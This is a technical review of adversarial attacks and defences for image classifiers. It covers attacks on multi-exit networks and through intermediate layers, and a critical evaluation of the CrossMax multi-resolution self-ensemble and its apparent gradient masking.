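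Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, found stronger transfer in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with four exits. When they took every prediction from exit 3, PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.0% if it targeted exit 4 and to 45.9% if it targeted exit 3. The last exit of their ResNet-18 classified 84.8% of clean images correctly. If exit 3 was about as accurate, the attack on exit 4 lowered its accuracy by roughly three-quarters as much as the attack on exit 3 did.

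The remaining gap is large enough to make a test's results misleading. Under AutoAttack, accuracy at exit 3 was 55.9% with the max-average attack but 42.4% with an attack on exit 3 itself. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier papers overstated robustness because they attacked a fixed set of exits, regardless of which exits the defender used. They propose that the attacker first work out which exits are likely to produce the prediction and then target those.

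Xu and colleagues also turned this gap into a defence that draws a set of exits at random for each image. The attacker knows the probability of each set but not which one is drawn. They treated this as a game and calculated the probabilities that preserve the most accuracy against the attacker's best choice of target. For an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the random choice raised accuracy from 46.1% to 47.0% under 100-step PGD and from 43.1% to 46.1% under AutoAttack.

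### Networks without adversarial training

The same defence barely protected a VGG-16 without adversarial training, which kept 1.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack. The defender uses the calculation to find sets of exits that an attacker cannot easily fool together. Accuracy this close to zero suggests that no useful sets existed, and that one perturbation could usually fool whichever exits the defender drew. Of the two made-up networks, this VGG-16 behaves more like network B.

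Attacks that target only the final output can also fool the early exits of undefended networks. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked a VGG-16 with 14 exits on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, and accuracy fell from 89% to 29%. Their measure of how early images leave implies that the attacked images used about 21% of the network's computation on average, so most of the wrong answers must have come from exits well before the end. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 12% accuracy and 45% of the computation for what appears to be the same test. Their plots show that the attack changes the activations little after the third block and much more after the eighth.

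Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, report even earlier failures. They attacked the final output of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet on both CIFAR datasets. In every case, the label at the first exit changed for more than 77% of the adversarial examples. This figure may be too high, because it could include images on which a weak first exit already disagreed with the final output before the attack.

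Haque and Yang then designed an attack to fool every early exit while preserving the final label. It succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-56, 35% for VGG-16 and 11% for MobileNet. Shared weights therefore do not force the exits to fail together. They attribute the low MobileNet figure partly to its last two exits being only two layers apart. But the attack succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-100 images for MobileNet, so spacing cannot be the whole reason. The attack minimised the perturbation without a fixed limit on its size, which makes it hard to compare with the others.

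### Why the two kinds of experiment differ

Attacks also spread between exits in undefended networks, so adversarial training is probably not the main cause. It does complicate comparisons, because it makes each exit harder to fool and so lowers the raw transfer figures.

Spacing explains some of the difference. On CIFAR-100, transfer between the first and last exits was half that between neighbouring exits, and the ResNet152 experiment attacked only five layers, mostly far apart. If Haque and Yang's figure is right, spacing would not explain failures at the first exit when an attack targets the last.

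The attacks on ResNet152 may also have been weaker than the PGD attacks on exits. PGD usually keeps raising the loss after the target exit misclassifies the image, which makes it more likely to fool other exits too.

The exits also differ from the ResNet152 probes. Kaya and colleagues shrink each feature map to at most 4 by 4 values before classifying it. For the first blocks of ResNet152, this would leave 4,096 activations, so an exit would have far fewer arbitrary weights than the probes did.

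Joint training remains a plausible cause. It encourages several exits to use the same features, so their pixel gradients may overlap far more than the random gradients in the toy calculation. But Hong and colleagues, like Haque and Yang, built on a design by Kaya and colleagues that also works with a frozen backbone. If they froze their undefended backbones, their results would be evidence against this explanation.

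A decisive experiment would train four networks of the same architecture, with a loss either at the final output only or at every exit, and with or without adversarial training. Researchers would then freeze the two networks trained only at the final output and add the same exits at the same layers. Using only images that every exit in all four networks classified correctly, they would attack each exit with the same PGD at several budgets and compare relative transfer at equal distances. They would also fit new linear probes to all four backbones to separate the effect of the features from that of the exits. No published study seems to have done this.

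If relative transfer were much higher in the jointly trained networks than in the frozen backbones, even when measured with the new probes, joint training would be the cause. If it were equally high in both, the milder drops in ResNet152 would more likely come from its widely spaced layers, large probes or a weak attack.

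## Attacks that use the intermediate layers

Attackers have also used hidden layers, at first mainly to improve transfer attacks, which they craft on their own network (the source) and use against one they cannot see inside (the victim). An attack on the source's output often exploits quirks specific to the source. Different networks tend to learn similar features in their middle layers, so an attack that disturbs those features may transfer better.

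### Enlarging an existing attack at a middle layer

Huang's Intermediate Level Attack, or ILA, begins with an adversarial example x′ that an ordinary attack has made on the source. It then returns to the clean image x and searches for a new image x″ within the budget. The new image should shift the activations at a chosen layer in roughly the same direction as x′ does, but further. The two shifts at layer l are

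Δ′ = h_l(x′) − h_l(x) and Δ″ = h_l(x″) − h_l(x)

and ILA maximises their dot product, Δ″ · Δ′. The budget limits the size of the change in the pixels but not in the activations, so there is often room for a larger shift.

The dot product with the original shift is larger when the new shift is longer and when its direction is closer to the original's. Suppose a layer has two activations and the original shift is (3, 4). Doubling it to (6, 8) gives a dot product of 50. A shift of (8, 8) gives 56 because it is longer, although its direction is slightly different. A shift of (12, 0) is longer still but gives only 36 because its direction is much further from the original's.

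To choose the layer, the attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer of the source. For each run, they plot the ratio ‖Δ″‖/‖Δ′‖ at every layer, which measures how much ILA has enlarged the original shift there. Huang's rule is to attack the last layer whose run still produces a peak in this graph. In a ResNet18 with layers numbered 0 to 6, this is layer 4. The attacker can apply the rule without access to the victim. On CIFAR-10, when ILA started from MI-FGSM (repeated FGSM with momentum), the rule picked the best layer for nine of the twelve pairs of source and victim. In the other three, the best layer would have lowered the victim's accuracy by at most another 1.3 percentage points.

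The table shows the accuracy of three victim models on adversarial examples made with ResNet18, first with the ordinary attack alone and then with ILA at layer 4.

| Starting attack | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 33.8 → 30.6% | 35.1 → 30.4% | 45.1 → 37.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 85.4 → 41.7% | 84.4 → 41.7% | 90.6 → 57.3% |

Carlini-Wagner examples barely fool the source model, so they transfer badly and ILA can improve them much more. On ImageNet, ILA also improved attacks designed for transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source and a perturbation budget of 0.06, applying ILA to one of these attacks lowered the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 36.3% to 15.2%.

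Huang attributes the advantage of the middle layers to two opposing trends. In deeper layers of the source network, the shift caused by an ordinary attack is a better guide because it lines up more closely with the shift caused by a perturbation that fools several networks. But the last few layers are almost linear, and an ordinary attack has already found nearly the best shift there. To test the second trend, Huang added three layers near the end of a ResNet18. When these layers were nonlinear, ILA lost less of its effect towards the end of the network.

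The February 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* includes ILA and several successors. One successor, the Feature Importance-aware Attack, targets the features that matter most for recognising the object.

### Imitating the features of another class

ILA makes the victim misclassify an image but does not control which wrong class it predicts. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) targeted a chosen class by moving an image's activations at one layer towards those of an image from that class. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.07, examples made on DenseNet-121 led ResNet-50 to predict the chosen class for 75% of images, compared with 43% for the best attack on the output. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were only 2.6% and 2.3%.

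A single picture may represent its class poorly, so Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, trained small classifiers on the source model's hidden layers and raised the probability they gave to the chosen class. Their attack also rewarded moving the activations far from their original values. Between the same two architectures on ImageNet, it succeeded 31% of the time at a budget of 16/255, compared with 2% for an attack on the output. The later attack in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* combined five hidden layers with the output and succeeded 58% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, where attacks on the output alone stayed below 5%.

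### Adding hidden predictions to a white-box attack

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, used hidden layers in white-box attacks on defended networks. They froze each network and trained a small classifier on every residual block. The classifier averages each channel of the activations over the whole image, then applies one linear layer. The attack combines the scores from one of these classifiers, z_l, with the output's scores, z_out:

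z = β · z_out / σ_out + (1 − β) · z_l / σ_l

Each σ is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Dividing by σ puts the two sets of scores on the same scale and helps keep the gradient from vanishing. If the hidden classifier is already wrong, β becomes 1 and the attack concentrates on the output, which must be wrong for the attack to succeed. Yu and colleagues tried several values of β and found that the second-to-last residual block was usually the best to include.

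They attacked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for six of them.

| Defence | Reported by its developers | Under AutoAttack | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| MMA training | 47.2% | 40.2% | 39.7% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% | 35.1% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
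| Manifold regularization | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

LAFEAT's results were up to 77 points below the developers' figures, but AutoAttack's were nearly as low. Across the 20 models, the median gap between the two attacks was about 0.2 points and the largest was 2.3. But even a version of LAFEAT that used at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with AutoAttack's 8,300, beat AutoAttack on all 20 models and on four CIFAR-100 models.

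Some of that improvement came from LAFEAT's other changes, which were a new loss, a shrinking step size and the use of several target classes. With those three changes but no hidden layer, the attack beat AutoAttack on 9 of 14 defences, and adding a hidden layer raised that to all 14. In a separate test on a WideResNet with ordinary adversarial training, including a hidden layer lowered accuracy only from 41.2% to 41.1%.

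The hidden layer also seems to speed up the attack. Against TRADES, an untargeted version of LAFEAT needed 15 steps to do better than AutoPGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts. It needed four steps against another defence and 160 against a third.

### An attack that never uses the output

*Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has only the early layers of a network and does not know the image's label. An attacker could get these layers if a company published them as a general feature extractor.

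The attack relies on batch normalisation, which subtracts each activation's average over the training images and divides by its standard deviation. The square of each normalised activation then averages 1, so the squares of d activations add up to about d, and the activation vector is about √d long. If this length varies little between images, their activation vectors all lie close to a sphere centred on zero, and the point on the sphere farthest from a given image's vector is on the opposite side.

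The attacker therefore wants to minimise the cosine of the angle between the original and the altered activations:

cos θ = h(x) · h(x′) / ( ‖h(x)‖ ‖h(x′)‖ )

At the start, x′ equals x and the cosine is at its maximum of 1, so its gradient is zero. The attack therefore first reduces the length ‖h(x′)‖ for some steps, which pushes the activations towards the centre and usually also a little to one side. The cosine's gradient is then no longer zero, and the attack switches to minimising the cosine. At each step, it combines the gradients from the last two blocks it has access to.

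Ghose and colleagues tested this radial attack on ImageNet networks, using only the first three-quarters of each network's blocks. The table gives the accuracy of the full network at a budget of 0.03.

| Network | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | Radial attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 69.4% | 2.0% | 23.4% | below 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.8% | 8.2% | 14.0% | below 0.1% |
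| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 77.2% | 10.2% | 5.0% | below 0.1% |

The radial attack was much weaker than PGD, which uses the label and the whole network. It was stronger than FGSM on ResNet-152, but it took 40 steps and FGSM took only one. The comparison with random noise matters more here because it shows that the attack exploits specific weaknesses in the early blocks. When Ghose and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.06, accuracy fell below 2.5% on all three networks.

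The attack was weaker when it used fewer blocks. On ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks and 73% clean accuracy, the attack reduced accuracy to 6% with the first 12 blocks, 26% with the first 10 and 54% with the first 8.

Another test used a ResNet-50 whose last group of blocks had been retrained on CIFAR-100. An attacker who used only the unchanged blocks still reduced accuracy to 2.3% at a perturbation budget of 0.03, compared with 64.4% under random noise. The attack therefore did not depend on how the original final layers separated classes.

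It is less clear how much of the weakness comes from batch normalisation. On ResNets trained without it, the attack did about as well as random noise. However, it worked on vision transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation. At a budget of 0.1, it reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 to 16.7%, while PGD reduced it to 5.7%. Batch normalisation may make a network more vulnerable, but the attack does not require it.

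### Whether these attacks contradict layer decorrelation

In ResNet152, attacks on the early and middle layers mostly left later predictions correct. This seems to conflict with the fact that attackers can fool a whole network through its middle layers.

ILA and LAFEAT do not really conflict with that result, because both use information from the output. ILA copies its direction from an example that already fools the source's output, and LAFEAT includes the output's scores in its loss. The radial attack does not use the output, but its strongest results come from deep in the network. Three-quarters of the way through the ResNet152 that Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested would be around layer 40 of 53, probably close to the late group of layers. With only half the blocks of ResNet-34, the radial attack removed about a quarter of the correct predictions at a similar budget, so most stayed correct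 there too.

The remaining conflict could come from the attacks' different objectives. A small perturbation δ changes a layer's activations by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. An attack on a linear probe is designed to lower the probe's margin, which changes by approximately w · Jδ for some fixed vector w. A displacement attack is designed to increase ‖Jδ‖, the size of the change in activations, so it can use whichever directions the first layers amplify most.

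Suppose a layer passes on two quantities, a and b. Within the budget, an attacker can change a by up to 1 or b by up to 10, but not both. The probe's margin is 0.5 + a, and the margin at a later layer is 4 + a + b.

| Goal of the attack | Change | Size of the change | Probe's margin | Later layer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the probe | a = −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Move the activations as far as possible | b = −10 | 10 | 0.5 | −6 |
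| Move the activations as far as possible | b = +10 | 10 | 0.5 | 14 |

The attack on the probe fools the probe but leaves the later layer's prediction correct. The displacement attack can do the reverse, but only if it moves b in the harmful direction. ILA takes this direction from its starting example. The radial attack isn't given a direction, so it relies on large displacements usually being harmful. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) attacks classifiers of images with many colour bands. It uses displacement on the similar assumption that distances between intermediate features correlate with distances at the output.

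In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and colleagues compared three untargeted attacks on the same layers, at 4/255 and 8/255. The attacks lowered the true class's probability in a hidden classifier, moved the activations as far as possible, or did both. Moving the activations generally caused more errors in the victim model than lowering the probability, and doing both usually caused the most. They found that attacks on early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the chosen class at the output. They concluded that the network amplifies these perturbations without steering them towards a particular class.

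Other results from the same paper are less favourable to this explanation. In targeted attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-50, raising the chosen class's probability in the hidden classifier made 64% of predictions wrong. Adding a displacement term increased this to 82%, but replacing that term with one that lowered the original class's probability increased it to 92%. Fooling the hidden classifier more effectively therefore caused more errors than displacement did. All these figures come from a victim model separate from the source, so they do not directly show what happened in the source's later layers.

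Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the explanation, showing that an attack on a hidden classifier can be enough to make the output wrong. They ran PGD against a classifier on the 17th convolutional layer of an undefended WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The loss included neither the output nor a displacement term, but the attack disturbed features throughout the network and made the final predictions wrong. Their illustration covers only images of aeroplanes, but similar attacks on single residual blocks also transferred well to the outputs of several defended networks.

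The design of the classifier may matter as much as the goal. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes gave a separate weight to every activation at every position in the image, so an attack could fool them through many small local changes that later layers average out. Yu and colleagues' classifiers used only each channel's average over the whole image, so an attack had to change how strongly a feature appeared overall, and later layers are more likely to pass on such a change.

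Nobody seems to have compared these possibilities on one network. Researchers could attack each layer of ResNet152 through both kinds of classifier and by displacement, with the same budget and number of steps, and measure the effect on every later layer. If attacks on the averaging classifiers spread much further, some of the layer decorrelation would come from the probes. If only displacement spread further, the attack's goal would better explain the decorrelation. In both cases, the original grid would overestimate how well later layers withstand attacks on earlier ones, because an attacker can choose whichever method does the most damage.

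## The CrossMax self-ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based a defence on the layer decorrelation they had found in ResNet152. If an attack on one layer leaves distant layers' predictions correct, fooling many layers at once should require a larger perturbation. Their classifier takes in several blurred and noisy copies of an image, predicts the class at every layer with a linear probe, and combines the predictions with a rule they named CrossMax.

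Later tests found much lower robust accuracies than those reported for the CrossMax self-ensemble in 2024. Zhang and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), Fort disputed their first evaluation, but his preliminary figure for CIFAR-100 under adaptive attack was only "> 20%".

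The two researchers wanted robustness without adversarial training. In a 2024 forum post, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, Fort argued that adversarial training corrects wrong answers one at a time, so it cannot keep up as images get larger and the number of classes grows. He looked to human vision for an alternative and claimed to have matched or beaten the best published robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. A large saving is plausible because the method finetunes an existing network for a few epochs, but the comparison relies on robust accuracies that turned out lower in later tests.

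### Four copies of one image

The network takes in four versions of each 32-by-32 photograph. One keeps the full resolution. The others shrink the photograph to 16, 8 or 4 pixels a side and then enlarge it to 32 again, which leaves it increasingly blurred. Together they form one input with 12 colour channels instead of three:

x̄ = [ s₃₂(x), s₁₆(x), s₈(x), s₄(x) ]

Here s_r(x) is the version that has passed through resolution r. Each version also receives random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The network may therefore classify the same photograph differently on different runs.

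The design imitates the eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements and sees less detail and colour away from the centre of its gaze. These movements are usually thought to stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that they also make vision more robust, but their experiments do not test this in eyes. They chose the four resolutions arbitrarily.

Blurring limits what an attacker can do to the coarser copies. In the coarsest one, each value summarises a block of 64 original pixels. If shrinking the image averages these pixels and the attacker changes each by 8/255 with random signs, the changes mostly cancel and the average moves by about 1/255. To move it by the full 8/255, the attacker must push all 64 pixels the same way. The attacker controls only 48 separate values in this copy (16 blocks in three colours), compared with 3,072 in the original. Fort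 and Lakshminarayanan also describe the stack as reducing the number of dimensions available to the attacker.

But the full-resolution copy is still in the stack, so blurring protects the network only if it has learned to rely on the coarser copies. The noise does not hide the attack either, because it mostly cancels out over many pixels. Its standard deviation is 0.1 in one part of the paper and 0.2 in another, at least three times the attacker's budget of 0.031 per pixel value. Yet in the weighted sum of 3,072 inputs that an attack could shift by 0.96, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically causes a shift of only about 0.055. If the noise helps, it probably works by changing what the network learns.

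To adapt a pretrained ResNet152, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced its first layer with one that accepts 12 channels and its last layer with one for the new classes. They then trained the whole network on clean images with a very small learning rate, which they considered essential. Larger learning rates could produce good clean accuracy but not robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

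The length of training therefore matters, but the sources give different figures for it. The main text describes 10 epochs followed by 3 at a tenth of the learning rate, while the caption of the results table gives 20 epochs. Jabary found 6 epochs in the settings released later. The released code also shuffled the order of the resolutions, a step missing from the paper. In Jabary's tests, shuffling alone reduced robustness, but it helped when combined with noise and adversarial training.

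### From 54 predictions to one

After training the backbone, Fort and Lakshminarayanan added a linear probe at each layer. Fort says the full version has 54 layers. The grid of attacks that inspired the defence appears to come from a ResNet152 with ordinary input, so it does not show how well attacks transfer between layers in the new backbone.

The usual way to combine predictions is to average their scores. One layer with an extreme score can then decide the result, and an attacker can concentrate on that layer. CrossMax is meant to prevent this. If Z(n, c) is the score that predictor n gives to class c, the rule has three steps:

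1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all its scores: A(n, c) = Z(n, c) − max over c′ of Z(n, c′)
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it: B(n, c) = A(n, c) − max over n′ of A(n′, c)
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the k-th highest score: Y(c) = median over n of B(n, c)

The predicted class is the one with the highest Y. Step 1 is included because adding the same number to all of a predictor's scores could increase its influence on the ensemble without changing its own probabilities. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call step 2 less intuitive, and intended it to make a class win through consistent support from many predictors rather than one unusually high score. Step 3 limits the influence of any single predictor.

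In the following example, two layers correctly favour dog and an attack has made a third favour car.

| Stage | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, original scores | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2, original scores | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Layer 3, attacked | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Mean of the original scores | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 1 after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Layer 2 after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Layer 3 after step 1 | −10 | 0 | −11 |
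| Layer 1 after step 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Layer 2 after step 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Layer 3 after step 2 | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| CrossMax (median after step 2) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The mean picks car, and CrossMax picks dog. The plain median of the original scores, (3, 2, 0), also picks dog. If all of layer 2's scores rise by 10, to (14, 12, 9), layer 2 still favours dog by the same margin, but the plain median becomes (3, 12, 1) and picks car. The CrossMax result does not change, because of step 1.

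Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea for CrossMax from the second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding more than an item is worth to you cannot lower the price, and you may end up paying more than the item is worth. In CrossMax, the predictors are like bidders for each class. Raising layer 3's score for car from 12 to 1,000 would not change the result, because the median comes from another layer. They add that the layer supplying the decisive score changes as the attacker raises that score, so the attacker has to keep changing targets.

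A second-price auction discourages a lone bidder from overbidding, but bidders can defeat it by colluding. This weakens the analogy for security, because an attacker who controls the pixels can influence all the layers together, which is closer to collusion. In the example, making one more layer favour car would be enough.

### The k-th highest score

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the median score for networks of similar quality. For the layers of one network, they used the k-th highest score, because early layers are less accurate than late ones. The main text sets k to 3, while a later ablation (a test that removes or rearranges parts of a method) uses 2. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. Jabary preferred 2 overall, though 3 was 0.1% better on CIFAR-10.

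With such a small k, only a few layers need to rank a class first for it to get the highest possible final score, which is 0. Step 1 sets the score of each layer's top class to 0, and no score is higher. Step 2 leaves these zeros unchanged, so any class that at least k layers rank first ends with a score of exactly 0.

With 54 layers and k = 3, the true class keeps the top score of 0 as long as any three layers rank it first. A wrong class that three layers rank first also scores 0, so the two tie, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking ties. Ties probably caused few errors on clean images, where the self-ensemble was nearly as accurate as its backbone. They could matter more under attack, since an attacker could produce one by making only three layers rank a wrong class first.

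### Ten separate networks

CrossMax can also combine separate networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan finetuned ten pretrained ResNet18s and attacked the ensemble with the first two attacks in AutoAttack. When they combined the networks' scores with a mean or a plain median, accuracy fell to about 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. With CrossMax, the ensemble still classified some images correctly at 10/255.

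CrossMax's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 times that of standard ensembling. The graph's caption gives this ratio for 6/255, but the text gives it for 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the ratio was 12. Such ratios are hard to interpret when the smaller accuracy is close to zero.

The ablation is more informative. It compares every combination and order of the first two steps, at a budget of 4/255.

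| Normalisation before the median | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Step 1 only | 4% |
| Step 2 only | 0% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0% |
| Step 1, then step 2 (CrossMax) | 22% |

Only the published order helped. In a second ablation, on a self-ensemble with light adversarial training, that order combined with the k-th highest score also gave the best result.

The two variants that score 0% may fail even without an attack. Suppose three predictors score a clean image for dog, car and cat as (3, 1, 0), (4, 2, −1) and (5, 1, 0). All three give dog the highest score. Applying step 2 first gives medians of (−1, −1, 0), so the ensemble picks cat. This happens because every cat score is close to the highest cat score, even though all of them are low. Applying step 1 afterwards changes nothing. The useful comparison is therefore between 4% with step 1 alone and 22% with both steps in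 the right order.

It is unclear why step 2 would help so much. After step 1, every class that some predictor ranks first already has a highest score of 0, so step 2 only raises the scores of classes that no predictor ranks first. In the worked example, it raised cat's median from −5 to −2. Raising these scores does not match the stated aim of preventing a class from "spuriously dominating". Step 2 could help the ensemble choose the true class if the attack had led all ten networks to several different wrong answers while the true class remained a close second in each.

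CrossMax may also just be harder to attack with gradients. If most of the networks favour dog, dog's final score is exactly 0, and small changes to the pixels don't change it. The score's gradient is therefore zero, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to lower the score. The scores for other classes have gradients, but each depends on only a few of the ten networks at a time.

Jordan's retest in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* supports this explanation. Jordan trained ten models and attacked their CrossMax ensemble with PGD, and the ensemble kept 77.8% accuracy. A standard ensemble of the same models classified 78.4% of the same attacked images correctly. The standard ensemble had no special protection, so the attack had evidently failed to find effective perturbations against the underlying networks.

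Jordan then attacked the standard ensemble and tested the resulting images on both the standard and CrossMax ensembles. Accuracy fell to 2.4% for the standard ensemble and 2.2% for CrossMax. Jordan concluded that CrossMax had masked the gradients, and suggested that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported a lower accuracy, about 17%, because their stronger attack partly overcame the masking. CrossMax added no measurable robustness for these ten networks. The retest did not cover layers of a single network or multi-resolution input.

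### What each part seemed to contribute

Fort and Lakshminarayanan first tested the self-ensemble on backbones without the stack of blurred copies. On CIFAR-10, it kept some accuracy against perturbations of up to 5/255, compared with around 3/255 for the last layer or the mean of all the layers' predictions.

This is a modest gain for so many layers. In the toy model with random gradients, attacking the average of just three unrelated probes lowers each margin half as much as a direct attack would, so the attacker would need a budget of 6/255 instead of 3/255. CrossMax combines predictions by a different rule than averaging, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the layers of a plain ResNet152 share many weaknesses. Reaching useful accuracy at 8/255 also required the multi-resolution input.

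For the multi-resolution networks, they used the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised classifiers, which runs AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss and then with the loss based on gaps between class scores. They did not tune the defence against these two attacks. The table shows their results at 8/255 without adversarial training. The "three checkpoints" are copies of one network saved after each of its last three epochs and combined with CrossMax, without using intermediate layers. The "three self-ensembles" come from three separate training runs.

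| Dataset and classifier | Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Cross-entropy attack | Score-gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 backbone | 128 | 89.17% | 41.44% | 32.81% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14% | 53.12% | 50.00% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three checkpoints | 128 | 91.06% | 67.97% | 61.72% | 59.38% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
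| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 self-ensemble | 1,024 | 76.94% | 64.06% | 51.56% | 44.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 backbone | 128 | 65.70% | 25.00% | 21.88% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100, self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 34.77% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three checkpoints | 128 | 66.63% | 47.66% | 39.06% | 37.50% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 40.63% | 37.32% |

In the reported results, the CIFAR-10 backbone reached about 41% robust accuracy with multi-resolution input alone. Combining its layers added about 12 points, and combining three self-ensembles added another 19. On CIFAR-100, combining the layers added 21 points to the backbone's 25%, but combining three self-ensembles added only two more.

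The CIFAR-10 samples are small, so the 12-point gain from combining layers amounts to 15 images out of 128. The 95% margin of error for this difference is also about 12 points if the two tests used different images, and probably smaller if they used the same ones. The gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their best results with the top RobustBench entries, which scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. They described their own CIFAR-10 result, 71.88%, as third place. That result was measured on 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way, too wide to establish a rank. The comparison was also informal, because the leaderboard excludes randomised classifiers.

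### Why the reported accuracy is higher than either attack's

In every row of the table, the reported robust accuracy is higher than the accuracy listed for either attack. For the three self-ensembles on CIFAR-10, the reported robust accuracy is 71.88%, compared with 68.75%. The gap is larger for the CIFAR-10 backbone, at 41.44% compared with 21.88%.

The probable reason is that the network draws new noise and new shifts each time it runs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan define adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when they run it again on the finished adversarial examples, so an image that fooled it during the attack may not fool it the second time. In the columns for the individual attacks, an image seems to count as misclassified once an attack has succeeded on it.

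Both ways of counting can be reasonable. Feeding the images in again estimates robustness to an attacker who has a single try, while the lower figures are more relevant if the attacker can keep trying. But the higher figure probably overstates robustness even to a single try, because an attack that stops after one lucky draw of noise produces weaker images than one that searches for perturbations that work under most draws.

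The choice of figures determines whether the method beat the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The three self-ensembles were more than five points ahead of the leading entry at 48.16%, but more than five points behind it at 37.32%. The choice also affects how much combining the layers appears to help. In the score-gap column, combining them doubled the CIFAR-10 backbone's accuracy from 21.88% to 43.75%, but in the reported figures it raised accuracy by just over a quarter.

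### Checkpoints and pretraining

The three checkpoints raised the CIFAR-10 backbone's reported accuracy from 41.44% to 67.97% without using intermediate-layer predictions, a much larger gain than the self-ensemble's. On CIFAR-100, they did about as well as three complete self-ensembles. Layer decorrelation therefore cannot explain most of the reported robustness.

The checkpoints also probably differed too little to protect one another. According to the main text, the last three epochs used a tenth of the earlier learning rate, so the three networks should have been nearly identical. A perturbation that fools one should usually fool the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found it "somewhat surprising" that combining such close copies worked so well. Jordan's test suggests that CrossMax made the networks harder to attack with gradients but not much more robust, which would explain the result.

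Fort and Lakshminarayanan also stressed that their method used no extra data. For ResNet152, this is true only of the finetuning, because the network was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet photo collection. They therefore trained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. Blending pairs of images during training improved robustness only when they also used the multi-resolution input.

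The resulting self-ensemble had a reported robust accuracy of 64.06% on 1,024 images, so the measured effect did not require pretraining. Its clean accuracy was 76.94%, about ten points below the pretrained self-ensemble's. The two were almost equal in the score-gap column, at 44.53% and 43.75%.

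## How the CrossMax defence held up under adaptive attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons to believe that their self-ensemble was robust and not just hard to attack with gradients. One was an ablation in which they replaced part of CrossMax with a plain average. The other was that attacks on the network tended to produce patterns that people could recognise. Zhang and colleagues, who published their evaluation in November 2024 and corrected it in 2025, found neither reason sufficient and diagnosed severe gradient masking.

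### The ablation

For the ablation, Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training and combined its layers in ten ways. Each version applied both, one or neither of CrossMax's normalisation steps, then took either the second-highest score or the mean. The table shows each version's robust accuracy.

| Normalisation | Second-highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
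| None | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| Step 1 only | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| Step 2 only | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Step 1, then step 2 (CrossMax) | 57.81% | 39.06% |

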